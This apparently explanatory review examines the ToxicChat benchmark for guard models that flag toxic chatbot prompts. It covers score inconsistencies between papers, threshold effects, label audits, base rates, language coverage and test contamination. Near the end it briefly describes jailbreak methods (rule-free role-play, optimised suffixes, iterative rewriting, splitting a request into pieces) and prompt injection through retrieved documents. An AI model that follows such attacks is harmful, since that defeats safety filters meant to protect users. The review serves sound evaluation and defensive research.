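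General-purpose chatbots can also detect toxic prompts if given suitable instructions. In tests that Wang and colleagues report, GPT-4o scored 74.5 when asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 64.0 and Claude 3.5 scored 54.6. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

The Qwen Team also translated ToxicChat into Chinese. NemoGuard's F1 fell from 75.6 to 51.0 on the translated prompts, while Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode fell only from 82.8 to 78.7. Specialising in another language can make a guard model worse in English. Hsu and colleagues built Breeze Guard to detect harmful prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, and it did much better than a leading general-purpose guard model on their Taiwanese benchmark but slightly worse on ToxicChat.

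### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The same tool can have very different scores in different papers, so ranking all these numbers together could be misleading. OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 of 20.6 in Lin and colleagues' test and 25.4 in *WildGuard*, but Islam and Surdeanu give 61.4, a figure they took from ToxicChat's own dataset page. OpenAI may have improved the tool in the meantime, but its AUPRC changed little, from 0.588 in Meta's test to 0.63 in the table that Elesedy and colleagues published later. Its precision fell from 84% in the original test to 55%, while its recall rose from 12% to 70%, as would happen with a lower threshold.

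GuardReasoner 8B's F1 also differs between papers, at 78.8 in *ConsisGuard* and 74.8 in Islam and Surdeanu's paper. This 4-point gap is fifteen times as large as ConsisGuard's lead over GuardReasoner.

Differences in training data matter most when comparing a model trained on ToxicChat's labels with one that wasn't. Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's AUPRC by 0.18, so a zero-shot score of 70 may be more impressive than a score of 80 from a model trained on the dataset. The zero-shot score is also more relevant to an operator whose policy differs from ToxicChat's.

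Scoring a guard model on the whole test half, rather than just the human-annotated portion, lowers its F1 only slightly if it rarely flags harmless prompts. Suppose the test half has 360 toxic prompts, and a model has 80% precision and 80% recall on the human-annotated portion. It catches 288 toxic prompts and raises 72 false alarms, for an F1 of 80. The rest of the test half is about 2,230 prompts, all counted as non-toxic. If the model flags 1% of them, it raises another 22 false alarms, and its F1 drops to about 77.6. The drop would be much larger for a model that flags harmless prompts more often.

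Most papers use only the toxicity label. Hsu and colleagues count a prompt as harmful if it is labeled either toxic or jailbreaking, but this probably makes little difference. They report 362 harmful prompts, about as many as the toxicity label alone should give, so few jailbreaking prompts can lack the toxicity label.

The scores also come from different versions of the dataset. Meta published its Llama Guard results before version 0124 came out, while LMSYS tested ToxicChat-T5-Large on 0124. *LoRA-Guard* lists both models' scores in the same table.

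AUPRC and F1 can rank models differently even on the same prompts. LoRA-Guard built on Llama 2 7B has a slightly higher AUPRC than the version built on Llama 3 8B (0.91 against 0.90) but a lower F1 (0.81 against 0.83). Llama Guard 4's F1 of 51.3% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the original Llama Guard, which has an AUPRC of 0.626.

### What a threshold can do

Islam and Surdeanu's guard model, LEG, shows how much F1 can depend on the threshold alone. LEG is a small classifier that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words responsible. The researchers trained it on version 0124 of ToxicChat, and the 86-million-parameter version had a recall of 89.5% on the test set but a precision of only 54.1%. This gives:

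F1 = 2 × 0.541 × 0.895 / (0.541 + 0.895) = 0.674

For every 100 toxic prompts, the model caught about 90 and wrongly flagged about 76 non-toxic ones. The researchers then chose a new threshold using a development set (data set aside for such decisions), and F1 on the test set rose to 75%. The model was the same and still ranked the prompts in the same order, so its AUPRC would not have changed.

A gain of more than 7 points is larger than the gap between WildGuard and NemoGuard in the table above, but it may not help every operator. Islam and Surdeanu don't give the precision and recall at the new threshold. If both were 75%, then for every 100 toxic prompts, the model would wrongly flag 25 harmless ones instead of 76, and miss 25 toxic ones instead of 10 or 11. An operator who worries mainly about missed prompts might prefer the old threshold, despite its lower F1.

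The researchers did not tune thresholds for their main results, to keep the comparison with other models fair. Without tuning, the 86-million-parameter LEG seems to benefit little from training on ToxicChat, with an average F1 of 68.7, compared with 67.6 after training on Aegis 2.0, a different safety dataset. The 304-million-parameter version gained far more from ToxicChat, scoring 78.6 compared with 70.0. The smaller model may have learned nearly as much from the data, but a badly placed threshold hid the benefit. However, tuning would probably have helped the version trained on Aegis 2.0 as well.

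Some of the very low scores in other papers may have a similar cause. In the *ConsisGuard* comparison, the 2B version of ShieldGemma has an F1 of 6.9 on ToxicChat and at most 14 on each of the other four prompt benchmarks, while the 9B version scores 67.9 on ToxicChat. Such low scores on all five benchmarks seem more likely to come from a threshold set too high than from the model's size alone, though the smaller model may also be worse.

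## Audits of the labels and limits of the sample

All of these scores are calculated as if ToxicChat's labels were correct. Two groups of guard-model developers have reviewed benchmark labels that their systems disagreed with, and both concluded that many should change. However, neither group applied ToxicChat's definition of toxicity, so their figures don't show how often ToxicChat's annotators made mistakes.

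### Two reviews of disputed labels

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks chatbot replies through a debate between AI agents. The system looks up relevant clauses in safety policies from OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons. One agent argues that the reply is harmful, another defends it, and a third judges. The judge gives one to three points for policy breaches and one to three for practical danger, and a total of five or six means "unsafe".

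The researchers ran CourtGuard on 270 ToxicChat items and investigated its disagreements with the labels. They changed a label only if all three human auditors accepted CourtGuard's reasoning, which happened for 39 items (14.44% of the sample).

Suleymanov and colleagues give three main causes. Some items had no reply from the chatbot, and the auditors counted these as safe however toxic the prompt was, because an empty reply can't enable harm. Merging ToxicChat's separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking into a single verdict also caused conflicts when the chatbot had refused a jailbreaking prompt. Many items also contained borderline sexual or harassing content, for which the MLCommons and OpenAI policies set different thresholds.

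The first two causes come from a difference in task rather than careless labelling. ToxicChat's annotators labelled prompts, while CourtGuard judges replies, so a refused jailbreak can correctly be "jailbreaking" in ToxicChat and "safe" in CourtGuard. The researchers attribute the changes mainly to this "objective mismatch", although elsewhere in the paper they call them label noise.

The new labels raised most systems' F1 scores:

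| System | Original labels | Audited labels |
|---|---|---|
| xGuard | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| WildGuard | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| CourtGuard on Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Three-judge vote on Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| CourtGuard on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.78 |

CourtGuard's best version gained the most, but the design of the audit favoured it. The auditors reviewed only the cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the original label, so every label they changed turned one of CourtGuard's errors into a correct answer. They missed any case where CourtGuard and the original label were both wrong. The auditors also considered CourtGuard's arguments before deciding, which may have swayed them.

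The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened. They fit a sample with 90 harmful items and 180 safe ones, in which the best version disagreed with 76 labels. The auditors sided with CourtGuard on 39 of these and left the other 37 alone. They changed about 28 labels from harmful to safe and 11 the other way. (Suleymanov and colleagues describe the sample as 180 toxic and 90 jailbreaking items, but then a system that flagged almost nothing could not have been 64% accurate, as one was.)

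The label changes weren't arbitrary, since WildGuard and the three-judge vote also improved, although neither was used to choose which labels to review. This improvement would be expected if the new labels describe the replies better. But the 14.44% is not an error rate for ToxicChat as a whole, partly because harmful items made up a third of the sample and only 7% of the dataset.

HaloGuard's developers reviewed a larger set of 1,420 errors from two rounds of testing on English safety benchmarks. They judged each error against their "constitution", the written safety rules behind most of their training data. By this standard, the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the model in 648, while 41 were too ambiguous to decide.

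The developers judged 77% of the apparent misses to be mislabeled, but only 3% of the false alarms. The prompts they reclassified from harmful to safe included requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. With the corrected labels, the smaller HaloGuard model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its average F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

The developers think that cautious annotators labelled too many borderline prompts as harmful. That may be true, but the developers had also trained the model to follow the constitution, so it would miss prompts that the constitution permits. A review based on the same constitution would not count those misses as errors. To their credit, the developers accepted almost all of the false alarms as real errors.

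The corrected scores are described as conservative because the audit did not review every model error. However, it did not review any of the model's correct answers, some of which might have been errors under the same rules.

The developers used seven benchmarks in their evaluation, including ToxicChat, but give no separate figures for it. Their overall finding may not apply to ToxicChat, because the Qwen Team found its annotators more permissive than most.

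### Labelling errors and policy disagreements

The Qwen Team argue in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that safety benchmarks follow inconsistent policies. They compared the precision and recall of several guard models on different datasets. WildGuard, for example, agreed well with the labels in Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, but flagged too much on OpenAI's test set.

The Qwen Team's own model shows the problem most clearly. The table gives the 8B version's F1 scores in strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts them as safe.

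| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's test set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raises the model's score by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis, although its judgement of each prompt stays the same. A developer who had to choose one mode would therefore score worse on one of the two benchmarks.

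The Qwen Team found that prompts were labelled less consistently than replies. They suggest that some benchmarks let borderline prompts through because the chatbot is expected to answer responsibly, while others are designed to block any risky prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Either approach could be reasonable, depending on how safely the chatbot responds.

Annotators would correct a labelling error if they applied their own rules more carefully, but more care would not resolve a policy disagreement. Suppose a user swears at the chatbot and calls it a piece of garbage. ToxicChat's annotators started from a definition of offensive language that covers insults, so they should label this message toxic. HaloGuard's developers discuss a nearly identical message and say their model is right to score it near zero, because the user isn't asking for anything harmful.

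Each label is correct under its own rules. HaloGuard's low score would count as a miss on ToxicChat, but a reviewer using HaloGuard's constitution would call the ToxicChat label a mistake. To find the true error rate, new annotators would have to apply ToxicChat's definition to a random sample of its prompts, including those where the labels and the guard models agree.

### Toxic prompts that the filter may have hidden

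The Perspective filter could have introduced labelling errors. Perspective tends to give low scores to text without offensive wording, so a polite request for something racist could fall below the cut-off and enter the dataset as non-toxic without any annotator reading it. ToxicChat was meant to draw attention to implicit prompts like these.

The filter probably missed few toxic prompts. If it missed 1 in 48, as Lin and colleagues estimated from their trial, it missed about 11 among the 7,599 prompts of the first stage. At the upper end of the margin of error, it missed about 60. Even 60 would be few compared with the 700 or so known toxic prompts, but it could be a sizeable share of the politely worded toxic prompts.

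A model trained on a toxic prompt that is mislabeled as non-toxic learns to treat it as harmless. In a test on the full dataset, a detector that flags the prompt is scored as raising a false alarm. The human-annotated portion doesn't include the prompt, so a test on that portion is slightly easier for detectors that miss the same kinds of toxic prompts as Perspective.

Lin and colleagues considered the estimated miss rate acceptable, and they don't say whether their later GPT-4 check covered the filtered prompts. A better estimate should be possible, because the annotators seem to have labelled all 2,756 second-stage prompts without a filter, and nearly 200 of these should be toxic. Anyone with Perspective scores from 2023 for these prompts could count how many of the toxic ones fall below the cut-off.

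### How typical the traffic was

ToxicChat covers two weeks of traffic to a single demo that had just launched, when some users probably wanted to see what it would refuse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logs from busier services such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard would better reflect the general public, but they had no access to them.

Two larger collections allow a rough comparison with ToxicChat. One of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes partly from the same demo. It shows that unsafe requests continued after the launch, but not whether the demo's users resembled those of other chatbots.

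WildChat is more useful for that purpose. Wenting Zhao and colleagues released it in 2024, after collecting about a million conversations from people who agreed to have them published in return for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of users' messages in WildChat and about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The 7% of ToxicChat prompts that are toxic comes mostly from human judgement, so it isn't directly comparable with those percentages, though they look close. The precision and recall in Lin and colleagues' test imply that OpenAI's tool flagged only about 1% of ToxicChat, while the later figures on ToxicChat's dataset page imply about 9%. Because the result for a single dataset varies so much with the tool's version and threshold, ranking the three datasets this way would be unwise. At most, the comparison suggests that 7% isn't obviously strange for a free chatbot.

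All three collections come from services that people could use without an account. These services probably attracted more misuse than services that identify their users. An assistant for a company's own staff might receive far fewer toxic prompts.

### The effect of the base rate

The share of harmful prompts in the traffic, or base rate, has a large effect on precision. Suppose a guard model catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, then:

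precision = 0.80 × *b* / (0.80 × *b* + 0.03 × (1 − *b*))

In the human-annotated test portion of version 0124, Hsu and colleagues counted 362 harmful prompts out of 2,853, or 12.7%. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would include 127 harmful ones. The model would catch about 102 of them and wrongly flag 26 of the 873 harmless ones, for a precision of about 80%.

At ToxicChat's overall rate of 7.1%, the model would catch 57 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 28 harmless ones, for a precision of 67%. On a service where 1% of prompts were harmful, it would catch 8 and wrongly flag 30, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms. The model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones equally well in all three cases.

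The example assumes that harmless prompts are equally difficult everywhere, but in ToxicChat the prompts outside the human-annotated portion are the ones that received the lowest toxicity scores from Perspective. A guard model would probably flag less than 3% of them, so its precision on the full dataset would be somewhat better than 67%. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on their own traffic before relying on a precision figure from either version of the test.

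### Language and local knowledge

ToxicChat is almost entirely in English, and Lin and colleagues warn that it may not represent conversations in other languages well. Translating the prompts, as the Qwen Team did, tests whether a guard model can process another language but doesn't add examples of the kinds of harm that speakers of that language encounter.

Hsu and colleagues wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin to test for local harms. One imitates a notice from the shopping platform Shopee and tells the buyer to verify their identity. Another calls someone "very Hakka" for haggling over a small sum, an ethnic stereotype about stinginess. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 had an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat but 0.18 on the Taiwanese scam prompts. Hsu and colleagues' own Breeze Guard, when it reasoned before answering, scored 0.49 on ToxicChat and 0.93 on the scam prompts.

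A Taiwanese bank that chose a model by its ToxicChat score would therefore pick the wrong one. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Hsu and colleagues designed both the test and Breeze Guard's training data around the same six categories of harm.

### First messages and old jailbreaks

Lin and colleagues don't justify keeping only the first message of each conversation. A guard model could do very well on ToxicChat and still miss a user who begins with harmless questions about a novel and works up to a request the chatbot would have refused at the start.

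The jailbreaks are old, and there are too few of them to measure jailbreaking recall precisely. The published examples mostly ask the chatbot to play a character without rules. The other test sets in Suleymanov and colleagues' paper include several newer kinds of attack. In one, a program adds a string of optimised text to a harmful request. In another, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the chatbot complies. A third breaks the request into pieces that look harmless on their own.

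Chatbots can now read web pages and use other software, which gives attackers new ways to manipulate them. HaloGuard's developers point out that a document an AI agent retrieves may contain malicious instructions even when the user's message is harmless. No collection of user prompts, including ToxicChat, can test for this.

### Four annotators and one label

All four annotators co-wrote the paper and worked at the same university. Their high agreement shows that they understood one another's rules, but people of other ages, backgrounds or countries might judge toxicity differently, especially for sexual content and jokes about groups. Lin and colleagues defend labelling the data themselves on privacy grounds. They concede that a much larger dataset labelled entirely by people would be better, but say it would be very costly and that researchers needed a dataset soon.

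A more practical problem is that ToxicChat labels toxicity only as yes or no. Suleymanov and colleagues count 53 items with sexual content and 21 with harassment in their sample of 270. The operator of an adult fiction site might want to allow most of the sexual content and block all of the harassment, but the label doesn't distinguish between them. A crude joke also counts the same as a request for racist propaganda. Two guard models with the same F1 could therefore fail on very different prompts, and an operator would have to read the errors to find out.

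### Public training and test data

Both halves of ToxicChat, including the labels, have been public since 2023. Developers can legitimately train on the first half, but the second half, which is the test set, may also be in the web text used as training data for newer language models. A model trained on the test prompts and their labels could score well partly from memorization.

Lin and colleagues planned an access-request form, but it would do little to keep the test half out of training data once people had copied that half elsewhere. To measure how much a model benefits from having seen ToxicChat, researchers would need to collect new prompts and label them under the same rules.
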